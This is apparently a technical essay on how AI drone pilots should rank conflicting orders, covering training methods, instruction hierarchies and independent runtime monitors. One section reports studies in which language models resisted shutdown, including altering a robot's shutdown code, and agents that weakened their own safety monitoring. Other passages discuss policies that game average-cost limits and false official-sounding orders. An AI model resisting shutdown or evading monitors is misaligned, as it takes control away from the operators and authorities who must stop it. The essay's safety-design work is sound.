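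*Minimum-violation planning* is the search for the flight with the best set of scores. Many earlier planners reported failure if they couldn't satisfy every rule. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) describes a planner that keeps the most important rules by temporarily breaking lesser ones, as when a car leaves its lane to avoid a collision. Searching every possible path can be slow, but a drone choosing among twenty prepared actions has only a hundred scores to compare. Estimating those scores is harder, since the risk of harm is always uncertain. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends rulebooks to handle this uncertainty.

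A rulebook can leave two rules unranked. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) calls such rules "incomparable", as distinct from rules of equal rank. Instructions from two authorities may be incomparable if the law ranks neither above the other. The rulebook can't resolve that conflict, but it lets the operator find the missing ranking before it affects a flight.

One of Censi and colleagues' tests shows the risk of putting fault at the top of a planner's priorities. They gave the planner false data showing that two vehicles had appeared 12 metres ahead of a car that couldn't brake in time. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the other lane, which gave the car more room to slow down before it hit something. When collisions that were the car's own fault counted as worse, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way at a higher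 speed. A drone operator should keep fault out of the harm rule, or its drones may choose the landing that is easiest to defend in court over the one least likely to hurt someone.

nuTonomy's software had about 15 rules, and the team estimated that covering all the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. They thought regulators should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after public debate, and leave manufacturers to fill in the rest. The same division would suit drones. If each company decided for itself how much an airspace closure mattered, a controller couldn't predict what a mixed group of drones would do.

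### Why a points system fails

Many planning programs add rewards and penalties into one score. A delivery might add 1 point and a breach of a closure subtract 10. If a shortcut through closed airspace lets the fleet complete twelve more deliveries, the score rises by 2, so the software takes the shortcut. Raising the penalty to 1,000 only moves the threshold to 1,001 extra deliveries, which a company making thousands of deliveries a day could reach in a morning.

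In a points system, a large enough penalty works like a strict ranking if the possible gain is limited. A drone planning alone with one parcel can gain only 1 point, so a penalty of 10 always stops it. This no longer holds if the software plans for the whole fleet or if the penalty depends on time. At 10 points per minute, a three-second breach loses half a point, which is less than the delivery earns. Someone would have to recheck the penalty every time the business changed.

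Points are still useful between rules of equal rank, where Censi and colleagues allow weighted sums. An operator might weigh a slightly low battery against a slightly exceeded altitude ceiling, because it set both limits and can decide how much each matters.

### When a tiny gain in safety outweighs everything else

Strict ranking has the opposite fault. Suppose a controller tells a drone to leave to the east, and the software estimates the chance of injuring someone at 1.0 in 100 million going east and 0.9 in 100 million going west. A strict harm rule would send the drone west, against the controller's instruction, because of a difference too small to measure. Taken literally, the rule would also keep every drone on the ground, because not flying is safer than either route.

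The procedure includes tolerances because this objection is serious. If the harm tolerance is 1 in 10 million, both exits pass, and the drone goes east under the authority rule. Censi and colleagues similarly score how close a car passes to an obstacle. The score is zero beyond a chosen distance, so moving further away does not improve the score.

If the software compares flights in pairs, a tolerance for differences in risk can let it drift toward riskier flights. Suppose flight B is riskier than A by 0.8 of the tolerance, and C is riskier than B by the same amount. Each difference is within the tolerance, but C is riskier than A by 1.6 times the tolerance. The procedure avoids this by comparing every flight with the safest one on the list.

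Small risks also add up. If a fleet makes 10,000 such decisions a day and each one carries the full tolerated risk of 1 in 10 million, they add a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious injury every day, or about one injury every three years. The operator should therefore set the tolerance for each decision based on the total risk that the regulator accepts for the fleet.

A drone can also sensibly allow some tolerance when following an authority's instructions. No drone can hold position to the centimetre, and staying within 10 metres normally still counts as holding. The law-following AI workshop discussed a related worry, that automatic compliance could enforce rules more rigidly than their makers intended. At the edge of a closure, though, the drone should apply any margin on the safe side and aim to be out early.

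### Forty drones and 90 seconds

The forty drones are spread over a circle of 2 km radius, and the closure begins 90 seconds after the notice. We assume each drone flies straight towards the nearest edge at an average of 20 metres per second, which leaves some margin for wind and acceleration.

If the order reaches the drones after 5 seconds, they have 85 seconds left and can cover 1,700 metres. Only those within 300 metres of the centre fail to get out in time, which is (300 ÷ 2,000)², or 2.25%, about one drone in forty. If the order takes 45 seconds, they can cover only 900 metres. Those within 1,100 metres of the centre then fail to get out, which is (1,100 ÷ 2,000)², or about 30%, twelve drones. Delivering the order 40 seconds sooner would help those twelve more than any precedence rule.

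The ranking clearly requires the drones that can get out to leave, whatever the operator has ordered. Those with customers outside the circle can still deliver if the route gets them out in time, and the others wait outside or go home.

A drone that is already lowering a parcel when the notice arrives should finish only if it can still leave with, say, 20 seconds to spare in case the tether snags. Otherwise it should pull the parcel back up. No drone should start lowering a parcel after the notice arrives.

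A drone that can't leave in time should land before the closure begins, if it can reach a prepared site that is clear of people and away from the helicopter. Descending from 60 metres at 3 metres per second takes 20 seconds. With a 5-second delay, the drone near the centre has 65 seconds left for level flight and can reach a site up to 1,300 metres away. With a 45-second delay, it has 25 seconds and can only reach a site within 500 metres.

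Leaving late can be better than landing. A drone that starts 1,000 metres from the centre after a 45-second delay would be out 5 seconds after the closure begins, and the authority may prefer that to a landing in a crowded district. The operator should settle this with the authority in advance. If they agree that a drone may keep going when it will be out within 10 seconds of the closure beginning, four of the twelve drones can leave.

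The other eight drones start within 900 metres of the centre. Seven landing sites, one in the middle and six in a ring around it, could put each drone within 500 metres of a site. At least one site would need room for two drones, and probably more than one site would, since the drones won't be evenly spread.

Open, flat ground such as a park or a sports field suits a drone, but it also suits a rescue helicopter, so fenced yards and flat roofs are probably better landing sites for drones. The operator should ask the authority where the helicopter will land and remove nearby sites from every drone's list.

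If a drone can reach neither the edge nor a prepared site in time, it should usually keep flying outwards and tell the authority when and where it will leave. After a 45-second delay, a drone at the exact centre would leave 55 seconds late. The helicopter's crew can wait a minute if they know about the delay. Landing immediately would make sense only if the ground below was clear or the helicopter was already close.

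### Crowded exits and landing sites

Forty drones that each make a sensible choice can still get in one another's way. Leaving by the nearest edge helps because it sends every drone directly away from the centre, along paths that never cross. If all the drones start together and fly at the same speed, the distance between any two of them grows or stays the same. The circle's edge is about 12.6 km long, so 39 drones would cross it roughly 320 metres apart on average.

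Sending them all through one exit would be much worse. If drones have to stay 100 metres apart at 20 metres per second, one can pass every 5 seconds, so at most 17 can pass in 85 seconds. The operator would need at least three exits for 39 drones. If tall buildings or an airport block part of the edge, the operator might still have to use a few exits, and its software should then assign each drone an exit and a time.

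The drones should keep going for a few hundred metres once they are out, so that they don't block those behind them or hover in the helicopter's approach. They may then have to wait to land. If the depot has four pads and each landing occupies a pad for a minute, 39 drones need ten rounds, and the last group waits nine minutes. Some may not have enough battery for that. The operator should give the earliest landing slots to the drones with the least time to spare, and send any that can't wait to other sites.

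The AI pilots can't plan their exits separately, because identical software with the same map will tend to send neighbouring drones to the same landing site. The operator's central computer should assign every drone an exit and a landing site throughout the flight, update them every few seconds and check them against the rest of the fleet's. When a closure order arrives, each drone can then start leaving at once, even if the supervisor is busy or the link fails a moment later.

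### A hold with a failing battery

The drone in the earlier battery example has four minutes of charge and is three minutes from a landing site when a controller tells it to hold. Suppose the operator's manual requires a one-minute reserve on landing, which would mean leaving immediately. The authority's instruction outranks the operator's limit, so the drone holds, using its reserve. It reports at once that it can hold for 60 seconds and must then fly to the site.

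If the controller doesn't reply, the right action depends on what is below the drone. Over a city, a drone that keeps holding would eventually come down on a street, so under the harm rule it should fly to the landing site after 60 seconds, provided the route is clear of other aircraft. Over an empty field, it can land straight down without endangering anyone, so it should keep holding until it has just enough battery to descend. The operator may then have to collect it from the field, even though the landing site was close. The drone should still stay off the route to the site, because the controller may be keeping it clear for an aircraft that the drone can't detect, and a controller who received the early report had a minute to release the route.

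### An order to land against an order to leave

Suppose an authority orders all drones out of an area and a supervisor tells one of them to land. The drone is working normally and is 400 metres from the edge. It can be out in 20 seconds without endangering anyone, so it should refuse to land inside the area, leave, and land at the first suitable site beyond the edge, which also carries out most of the supervisor's order.

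If the drone's sensors show that a motor is about to fail, it should instead land at the nearest clear spot and tell the authority, because it could fall on someone if it flew another 400 metres over houses. The evidence of danger justifies landing, not the supervisor's order, which is the same in both cases.

The difficult case is a supervisor who reports a fault that the drone can't detect. The manufacturer may have just called about a dangerous batch of batteries, or the supervisor may be trying to keep the drone near its customer, and the AI pilot can't tell which. It should accept the report if the supervisor selects a specific fault from an approved list and a prepared site is available away from the helicopter. It should then send the authority the reason and the supervisor's name. This record makes it easier to hold a supervisor liable for inventing a fault.

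## Training the AI pilot to follow the right order

A learned AI pilot will follow a ranking of rules only if it is trained to, and the right training depends on the kind of software. A *control policy* takes in numbers, such as position, speed, wind and battery charge, and produces steering commands many times a second. Engineers usually train it in a simulator through reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method in which the software earns rewards for good results and gradually does more of whatever earned them. A *language model* reads and writes text. As an AI pilot, it might read a closure notice, plan a new route and send the drone's autopilot a command to fly to a certain point.

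A drone can use a language model to plan and a control policy to fly. The control policy doesn't process text, so persuasive wording can't mislead it, but the policy also can't respond to an instruction that its designers didn't encode as a number. Because the language model interprets text, it can handle orders its designers didn't anticipate, but a well-written false order can also mislead it.

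### How well language models fly drones

*An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) describes software that lets any language model command a drone through a server, which rejects commands that would breach a geofence. It reports 1,037 trials, scored from the aircraft's flight data, not the model's own account. Under the main scoring rule, 914 trials passed and 123 (11.9%) failed. Some trials failed for lack of capability, so 11.9% is not the rate of unsafe flights.

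In one mission, the model received an order that the drone should not carry out. Under the main scoring rule, a trial passes if the aircraft stayed safe, whether the model declined the order or the geofence blocked it. A stricter rule, meant to test the geofence, passes a trial only if the model attempted the flight and the server stopped it. Under that rule, 49 more trials fail, all because the model refused in words. An operator training an AI pilot would want to score refusals above blocked attempts, since it is better for the model to decline an unlawful order than to attempt it and be stopped by the geofence.

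A high success rate can also hide frequent failures to respond. *α³-Bench* (2026) tested language models that control drones over many exchanges on a simulated mobile network. Several, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 mini, had a mission success rate of 100%. The benchmark measured failures to generate a response separately, and the worst model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed 48% of the time. If forty drones each queried such a model about an airspace closure, about nineteen would get no response on the first attempt.

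*UAVBench* (2025) is closer to the problem of conflicting orders, because it includes questions on airspace policy, ethics and security. The best model, Qwen3 235B, averaged 82.7%, and GPT-5 Chat averaged 79.8%. Models scored lower on mission policy and compliance than on security. These scores come from answering questions, and a model that can state the rule may still break it if following it would leave a delivery unfinished. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher.

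### Why a limit on the average permits rare breaches

Constrained reinforcement learning is the usual way to build a limit into a control policy's training. Each simulated flight produces a reward *R*, such as a completed delivery, and a cost *C*, such as the seconds spent inside a closure. Training looks for the policy π that solves:

maximise E[*R* | π], subject to E[*C* | π] ≤ *d*

E means the average over many flights, and *d* is a limit that the operator chooses. A common method turns the limit into a price, λ, and trains the policy to maximise *R* − λ*C*. After each batch of flights, the software adjusts the price:

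new λ = old λ + *k* × (average cost − *d*), but never below zero

Suppose the limit is 0.1 seconds per flight, *k* is 10 and the penalty is 4. If a batch averages 0.3 seconds inside closures, the penalty rises to 6. If it averages 0.05 seconds, the penalty falls to 3.5. The penalty therefore adjusts automatically, unlike the fixed one in a points system.

The limit still applies only to the average. A policy that stays out of closures on 999 flights and spends 100 seconds inside one on the thousandth averages 0.1 seconds per flight, so it meets the limit. At that rate, a company making 5,000 flights a day would have five of these long breaches.

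A limit on the average time spent in closed airspace works even less well when closures are rare. If one flight in 1,000 meets a closure, a policy that ignores every closure and spends 25 seconds inside each time averages 0.025 seconds per flight, a quarter of the limit. The penalty would fall to zero, and the drone would never learn to leave. Because the policy is trained to maximize reward, it will tend to break closures whenever doing so increases its reward, until the average reaches the limit.

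The operator can fix much of this by changing what it averages. If it averages only the flights that encounter a closure, the policy that ignores every closure scores 25 seconds, 250 times the limit. The operator can also limit the average for the worst 1% of flights. The policy with one 100-second breach in 1,000 flights then clearly fails, with a score of 10 seconds, because the breach is averaged over only ten flights.

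A limit of zero would allow no breaches at all, because a cost that can't be negative averages zero only if it is always zero. No policy could meet that limit, since a drone deep inside a new closure can't always get out in time. The cost should therefore count only the time the drone takes beyond its fastest possible exit.

### Training in strict order

An alternative is to train for one objective at a time, applying the decision procedure's ranking and tolerances to whole policies instead of single flights. The software first discards every policy whose risk exceeds that of the safest policy by more than the tolerance. It then compares the remaining policies on how well they follow the authority's instructions, and continues down the ranking to deliveries.

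Suppose three policies are equally safe but differ as follows:

| Policy | Average seconds inside closures | Deliveries per 100 orders |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 96 |
| B | 0.04 | 94 |
| C | 0 | 60 |

With a limit of 0.1 seconds, constrained reinforcement learning chooses A because A delivers the most. Strict ordering with a tolerance of 0.05 seconds rejects A and chooses B. With no tolerance, strict ordering chooses C, which saves 0.04 seconds per flight compared with B but gives up more than a third of B's deliveries.

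Strict ordering prevents training from accepting breaches beyond the tolerance in exchange for more deliveries, but a low average can still include rare, long breaches. Policy B could be spending 40 seconds inside a closure once in every 1,000 flights. Ordered training is also harder to run because each objective needs its own stage, and random variation between batches of flights can make the software discard a good policy.

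For most fleets, it is probably better to leave the ranking to ordinary code than to teach it to a control policy. The code can compare the prepared fallback actions and pick one for the learned policy to fly. The policy then has to learn only how to reach an exit quickly in a crosswind, a kind of task that reinforcement learning does well.

### Teaching a language model whom to follow

A language model receives instructions from several sources in the same stream of text. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models on an *instruction hierarchy*, which ranks those sources. The system message, written by the company that provides the model, ranks highest, followed by the user's messages and then text from tools, such as a web page the model has opened. In a simple example from *IH-Challenge* (2026), the model should refuse a user's request for a PIN if the system message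 forbids revealing it.

Researchers collect conversations in which the sources of instructions agree, rewrite some so that a lower-ranked source contradicts a higher-ranked one, and reward the model for following the higher-ranked source wherever they conflict. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4 to rewrite half of the user prompts to contradict the system prompts. The model being trained had to work out how the two prompts related before doing the task. It was supposed to reject only the conflicting part of a request and still help with the rest. A drone needs the same skill to refuse a delivery during an airspace closure and offer to make it ten minutes later.

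A model can learn shortcuts in this kind of training. If every disagreement in the examples ends in a refusal, it may learn to refuse whenever two messages differ. *IH-Challenge* uses tasks designed to avoid such shortcuts. A program can grade them, and they are easy to carry out, so a failure usually means the model followed the wrong source. A second language model rewrites an attack prompt until it works, and the first model is then trained on that prompt.

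The newest result comes from Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), who divide every task into goals and constraints in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*. They found that the existing training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA contained no conflicts between two goals, a gap that matters a great deal for drones. When they trained two mid-sized open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B-it, on such conflicts, the models followed the hierarchy significantly better on many realistic tasks not seen in training. Adding the new examples to the existing sets also helped.

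The order "Deliver the parcel, but stay out of the closed area" sets a goal against a constraint. The forty drones over the city face two conflicting goals, because the operator wants them to go to their customers and the authority wants them to go to the edge. A language model trained only on the older training sets would have little practice with this kind of conflict, which is the most urgent a drone can face. Chen and colleagues recommend including goal-goal conflicts even though ordinary users of language models seldom create them. Training for a delivery fleet would routinely include them.

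An AI pilot has more to learn when its instructions come from more sources. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels, from platform governance at the top to tool outputs at the bottom, so the model has to rank ten pairs of levels correctly. Adding a sixth level for airspace authorities would raise the number of pairs to fifteen.

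Testing has lagged behind training. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) points out that IHEval, an earlier test covering messages and tool outputs, gives the model prewritten tool calls instead of letting it choose its own actions in an environment that changes in response. An AI pilot makes such choices almost constantly, so a good score on such a test is weak evidence of how it would fly.

### Where an airspace authority fits in the developers' rankings

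The large AI developers publish how they want their models to rank instructions from different parties. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) uses fixed levels of authority, while Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) gives each party a different degree of trust and calls the result "not a strict hierarchy". Microsoft published a 37-page draft code on 14 September 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Hennis (2026) analyses the code's chain of command in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*.

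| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft's draft, from Hennis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Root rules, OpenAI's system messages, developer, user, guidelines | Anthropic, operators, users, in roughly that order | The code, operator policies, user preferences |
| Instructions in tool outputs | No authority unless a higher instruction delegates it | Information, not commands | No authority by default |
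| Being stopped | Work ends at a set time unless someone renews it; sub-agents must respect requests to stop | Comply with a genuine request from Anthropic to pause, and object if necessary | Never resist interruption or shutdown |

Anthropic and Microsoft call the business that builds a product on the model an operator, while OpenAI calls it a developer. A drone company would usually be the operator, and its dispatcher or supervisor would be the user. None of the three companies' rankings includes an airspace authority. A closure notice would reach the model as tool output from a traffic service, so it would start with no authority.

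The drone company could delegate authority over the AI pilot to the airspace authority. Under OpenAI's rules, a developer can instruct the model through a developer message to obey verified airspace closures. But the company could withdraw the delegation, and it would be most tempted to when it wanted to fly through a closure.

The ranking can also account for the airspace authority through the law. OpenAI's root rules, which no developer can override, require models to avoid breaking laws or causing direct physical harm to people. A closure changes what is lawful, so a model could refuse to enter the closed airspace without treating the FAA as one of the parties it works for. This approach fits better, but it is vague about live instructions, because a controller's order to hold north of a bridge is harder to recognise as law than a published closure. Microsoft's draft states that its ranking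 doesn't alter anyone's legal obligations, which leaves the duty with the drone company and gives the model little guidance.

Other general-purpose rules would cause trouble in the air. OpenAI's models should default to inaction when two root rules conflict, and Anthropic says stopping "is rarely going to be harmful". But a drone that does nothing still occupies airspace and drains its battery. Under OpenAI's rules, a later message also replaces an earlier one at the same level. If two authorities shared a level, the drone would obey whichever spoke last, which would not have helped the Tupolev's crew over Überlingen.

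OpenAI also forbids its models from enforcing the law, for example by reporting wrongdoing on their own initiative. Telling the authority about an operator's unlawful order might count as enforcement, though refusing to enter closed airspace does not. An operator that wants its drones to report conflicts should explicitly authorise those reports before the flight.

*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes giving each instruction its own privilege value, wherever it appears in the text, and having the model follow the one with the higher value when two conflict. The operator's software could give a controller's instruction a high value after verifying the sender. But a controller outranks the operator only on where the drone flies, not on which customer gets which parcel. A single value can't express that limit, so the software would have to split a message by subject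 and give each part its own value.

The company that supplies the AI pilot is best placed to set the top of this ranking. It can train the model to obey verified airspace instructions within the sender's legal powers, and give the drone company no way to turn this off. The general developers' documents aren't enough by themselves, and they describe aims more than present behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully reflect its rules, and Hennis reports that Microsoft is not yet training models on its draft.

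### A training set built from pairs

A useful training set for this problem would consist of pairs of cases that differ only in one fact that changes the right action.

| What changes | The drone should comply | The drone should carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The regulator closes the street | A rival company's traffic service sends the same text in its own name |
| Time | The closure begins in 90 seconds | The closure ended ten minutes ago |
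| Place | A police force with power to do so orders the drone down in its own city | The same force sends the same order to a drone in the next city |

Since the wording is the same in both halves of a pair, a pilot can't use it to work out the answer. Operators should score pilots by the share of pairs in which they get both halves right. A pilot that obeys everything, or nothing, gets half of the cases right but none of the pairs. Random guessing gets a quarter of the pairs right.

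Combining three kinds of change, four kinds of conflict, five stages of flight and fifty city maps gives 3,000 pairs. The trainer should keep some cities and authorities out of training so that the final test shows whether the pilot learned the rule or memorised the maps. The same pairs work for a control policy if the trainer encodes the sender's powers, the start and end times and the boundary as numbers.

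Some pairs should contain an instruction that would cause harm if the drone followed it to the letter. An authority might order a drone to land at once while it is above a motorway, or to return to a depot that lies inside the closure. The drone should fulfil the instruction's purpose in a safer way, such as by landing on a clear roof 200 metres away, and report what it did differently. In the other example in the pair, the drone is above an empty field and should land exactly where it is. Without this second example, training would reward the pilot for deviating from every order it received.

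The evidence of harm in these cases has to come from the drone's sensors, its map or an approved fault report, not from an argument in a message. OpenAI has a similar rule for moral appeals from lower-ranked sources, such as a claim that thousands of people will die unless the model complies. The training set should include a drone equivalent, in which a dispatcher sounds desperate and insists that a patient needs the parcel, but the drone still waits outside the closure.

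A simulator can grade nearly all of this from the flight by measuring how many seconds the drone spends in closed airspace, how far it stays from people and whether it delivers the parcel. Grading the model's explanation instead would reward pilots that describe the right action but don't take it.

### Avoiding a pilot that obeys anything official

Genuine airspace closure notices tend to use formal language and reference numbers, so a language model may learn to obey any message that sounds official. If 80% of the genuine notices in a training set sound official and only 20% of the false ones do, a model that judges by tone alone will be right 80% of the time. The trainer can remove this clue by using official wording in half of the genuine messages and half of the false ones, and casual wording in the rest, which lowers the accuracy of judging by tone alone to 50%.

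The operator's software can also give the model something more reliable to use by recording the results of its five checks on each message in a field that the message's text can't change. OpenAI's message format works on the same principle, since the application sets each message's role and the model can't. Training should include messages that contain the words "verified by the FAA" when the field shows that the check failed, as well as poorly written messages that passed.

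An unverified message should be able to make the drone more cautious, but almost never less cautious. Another set of training pairs can teach this by keeping the same unverified sender and changing only the request. In one example, the sender asks the drone to leave a street, and in the other, to re-enter closed airspace.

Too many false closure notices in training can make the AI pilot reject real ones. In service, nearly all closure notices will be real. Suppose there is one false notice for every 1,000 real ones, and the pilot wrongly rejects 1% of the real ones. It would fly into ten closed areas for every false notice it received. The operator should test the pilot on a realistic mix of real and false notices as well as a balanced one, and count real notices rejected separately from false notices obeyed.

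### Whether models accept a stop command

Operators and airspace authorities both depend on being able to stop a drone. Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, tested this ability directly on a robot dog in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* The group put a language model in control of the dog, let it see through the dog's camera, and told it to patrol a room. Pressing a red button in the room, labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", would switch the robot off at its next action.

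When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, for example by changing the code behind the button. It did so in 3 of 10 trials on the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. With only ten trials, the true rate on the real robot could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 60%. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown made resistance less common but didn't eliminate it in simulation.

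Schlatter et al. (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran over 100,000 trials on 13 models, using only software and no robots. The models differed greatly, and some interfered with the shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. Models were also less likely to obey this instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, the reverse of what an instruction hierarchy is supposed to produce. An operator therefore can't assume that a model will obey a stop rule because the rule ranks highest.

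Researchers disagree about why models do this, though the danger to a helicopter crew is the same whatever the reason. According to a replication project published by BlueDot, researchers at Google DeepMind argued that ambiguous instructions explained Palisade's earlier software results better than self-preservation did. The results of Schlatter et al. give this argument some support, since the clarity of the instruction did affect them. But ambiguity is a less plausible explanation when a model interferes after being explicitly told not to.

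Misreading instructions is dangerous even when an AI does not resist them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

Operators can remove some of the ambiguity by defining "stop" for each stage of flight. It might mean holding position for a drone in open air, or pulling up the tether first for one lowering a parcel. Cutting the motors should be a separate command. The training set should include stop orders that arrive when the delivery is almost complete, because an unfinished task seems to provoke resistance.

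Training can also reduce the pilot's incentive to resist being stopped, which arises when a stop means losing its reward. If a delivery is worth 1 point and the drone had a 90% chance of completing it, the trainer can award 0.9 points at the moment of the stop, so the pilot's expected reward is the same either way. The estimate has to be accurate, because if the trainer awards 0.95, the pilot does better by getting itself stopped.

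*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article, discusses Thornley's theorems on the general problem. They show that agents meeting seemingly modest conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when doing so leaves them worse off. Useful qualities, such as patience and the ability to tell good options from bad ones, can strengthen this incentive. The article concludes that nobody can guarantee from inside the agent that it will stop, and that regulators should require permissions and external controls that work without its cooperation.

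## Independent monitors that enforce the limits in flight

A *runtime monitor* is a simple, separately checked program that watches the AI pilot and takes over when the drone is about to break a limit. It can keep the drone within its limits even when the AI pilot's training has failed. Engineers can check a short program that compares the drone's distance from a boundary with the room it needs to stop, but they can't check how a learned AI pilot would behave in every situation, because nobody wrote its behaviour out as rules.

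In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to *Simplex*, a design that Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998. A complex, high-performance controller handles normal operation, and a simpler, thoroughly checked one takes over if the first behaves incorrectly. Sha, who applied the design to aerospace in 2001, called this "using simplicity to control complexity". The operator can retrain the complex controller without redesigning the simple one.

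### One intervention from start to finish

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) sets out the arrangement for drones, with the AI pilot as the "complex function". An input manager checks the sensor data for consistency, and the monitor compares the data with the drone's limits. A switch passes on commands from either the AI pilot or a fallback controller, which carries out a prepared safe action. The standard requires evidence that every part except the AI pilot is reliable. A person may act as the fallback controller, but two supervisors couldn't take over forty drones in 90 seconds.

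Suppose an AI pilot misreads a notice and flies towards closed airspace at 20 metres per second. The monitor needs half a second to react, and the drone brakes at 4 metres per second squared.

1. The monitor calculates that the drone needs 60 metres to stop, and adds 5 metres for position error.
2. When the drone is 65 metres from the boundary, the switch disconnects the AI pilot and connects the fallback controller.
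3. The drone flies another 10 metres before it starts braking, then brakes over 50 metres and stops 5 metres short of the boundary.
4. The fallback controller backs the drone away to 80 metres and holds position, while the monitor tells the supervisor why it intervened.
5. The AI pilot regains control once it proposes a route that avoids the closure. If it heads for the boundary again, the fallback controller flies the drone home.

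If the monitor gave control back at 65 metres, a small position error could make control switch back and forth. The 2017 edition of the ASTM standard treats repeated takeovers in one flight as a possible sign that the complex function is faulty.

A monitor can also adjust the AI pilot's commands instead of replacing them. *Control barrier functions* do this by limiting how fast the drone may approach a boundary. A simple version requires:

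speed towards the boundary ≤ *k* × distance to the boundary

If *k* is 0.2 per second, the drone may approach at 20 metres per second when it is 100 metres away and at 10 metres per second when it is 50 metres away. It slows down smoothly and never has to brake harder than 4 metres per second squared, but it starts slowing earlier than the drone in the first example. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies control barrier functions to a crewed-size aircraft, the VISTA F-16 research jet.

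### A safe action must always remain possible

Like a geofence, a monitor has to act before the drone reaches the boundary, while the fallback controller can still complete a safe action. Call the drone's state, meaning its position, speed, battery charge and so on, *recoverable* if the fallback controller can do this without breaking a limit. The monitor then applies one test to each command from the AI pilot:

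Allow the command only if every state the drone could reach before the next check is recoverable.

A drone that starts in a recoverable state will then stay in one, because the monitor replaces any command that fails the test with a fallback action that the drone can still complete. This assumes that the monitor models the drone accurately, including its braking in the worst expected wind.

The test applies to battery charge as well as boundaries. A drone's state is no longer recoverable once it has too little charge to reach a landing site. To enforce a battery reserve, the monitor therefore needs data on which landing sites are open.

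According to Nagarajan and colleagues, designers must check that a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a fallback action will work in every condition in which the AI pilot will operate. If either is missing, they must add it or forbid the drone to fly in that condition.

A sudden closure can make a drone's state unrecoverable even if the drone has flown correctly. The operator can prepare by keeping every drone near a landing site. In the forty-drone case, a drone that receives its order after 5 seconds can land in time at any site within 1,300 metres. A monitor that enforced this distance throughout the flight would ensure that the drone could land in time, if the site was free and out of the helicopter's way. With only 45 seconds' notice, the distance would shrink to 400 metres, and few delivery networks could keep every drone that close to a site.

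### What NASA's Safeguard does

Safeguard is a small unit that NASA built to enforce boundaries and height limits independently of the drone's autopilot. It has its own positioning equipment. Before the flight, the operator loads one area the drone must stay inside and any number of areas it must stay out of.

In *SAFEGUARD*, Young, Dill and colleagues describe two lines that the drone would cross before reaching the limit. At the first, Safeguard warns the autopilot, which can still turn the drone away. At the second, it triggers a separate mechanism that can land the drone, open a parachute or cut power to the motors. The second line is as far from the limit as the drone could travel after losing power, so both lines move farther from the limit as the drone speeds up.

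In one test, a drone flew at 8 metres per second towards a prohibited area above a road junction. It backed away when Safeguard issued a warning, but then resumed its original route and had to back away twice more. A monitor can prevent a breach without improving the planner's route. In another test, the team simulated an autopilot that did not respond to the warning, and Safeguard made the drone land before it reached the prohibited area.

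NASA later tested Safeguard with a device that cut the motors' power cable. *Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report* (Geuther, Glaab and colleagues, 2020) describes 48 flights totalling four hours, two of which ended when the device cut the cable. The first cut was unexpected. The drone surged upwards when it switched to automatic flight, then began an emergency descent and drifted towards the boundary in the wind. Safeguard cut the power while the safety pilot was trying to regain control.

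Safeguard kept that drone inside the boundary, though the pilot might have saved it with a few more seconds. As it fell, the drone drifted about 6 metres farther sideways than a simple falling-object calculation predicted, and the second drone drifted about 3 metres farther, because wind and the slowing propellers carried them. Designers therefore need to measure real falls before they decide how much room to leave.

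Safeguard's simplicity has drawbacks. The version NASA tested received no radio messages in flight, so it would have enforced the limits loaded that morning but not the closure for the rescue helicopter. Another drawback is that cutting the motors, which may be acceptable over an empty field, could kill someone over a city.

### What ICAROUS adds

NASA's ICAROUS software plans routes around prohibited areas, avoids other aircraft and responds to Safeguard's warnings. *Testing Enabling Technologies for Safe UAS Urban Operations*, by Moore, Balachandran and colleagues, reports 123 research flights in 2017 and 2018, many with both systems aboard.

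In one test flight in March 2018, ICAROUS steered a drone around a prohibited area and later turned it away from a second drone. The second drone flew 20 metres higher as a precaution, so the test showed that ICAROUS could choose a turn, but not how well the turn would work if both drones were at the same height. The team had also placed one of the first drone's destinations outside the permitted area. The drone backed away from the boundary several times before ICAROUS dropped that destination and continued to the next. A delivery drone could likewise skip a customer whose address is inside closed airspace.

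The team saw no false alarms or missed detections from Safeguard. Even if all 123 flights had carried it, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about one flight in forty. At that rate, a company making 5,000 flights a day would have over a hundred false alarms a day.

Later NASA monitors can respond in more ways. Ancel (2022) describes one that selects a contingency when the risk rises and reports to the remote pilot what it has detected and done. In the flight tests that Ancel (2024) describes, similar monitors commanded the aircraft's response to hazards.

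### Monitors around learned pilots

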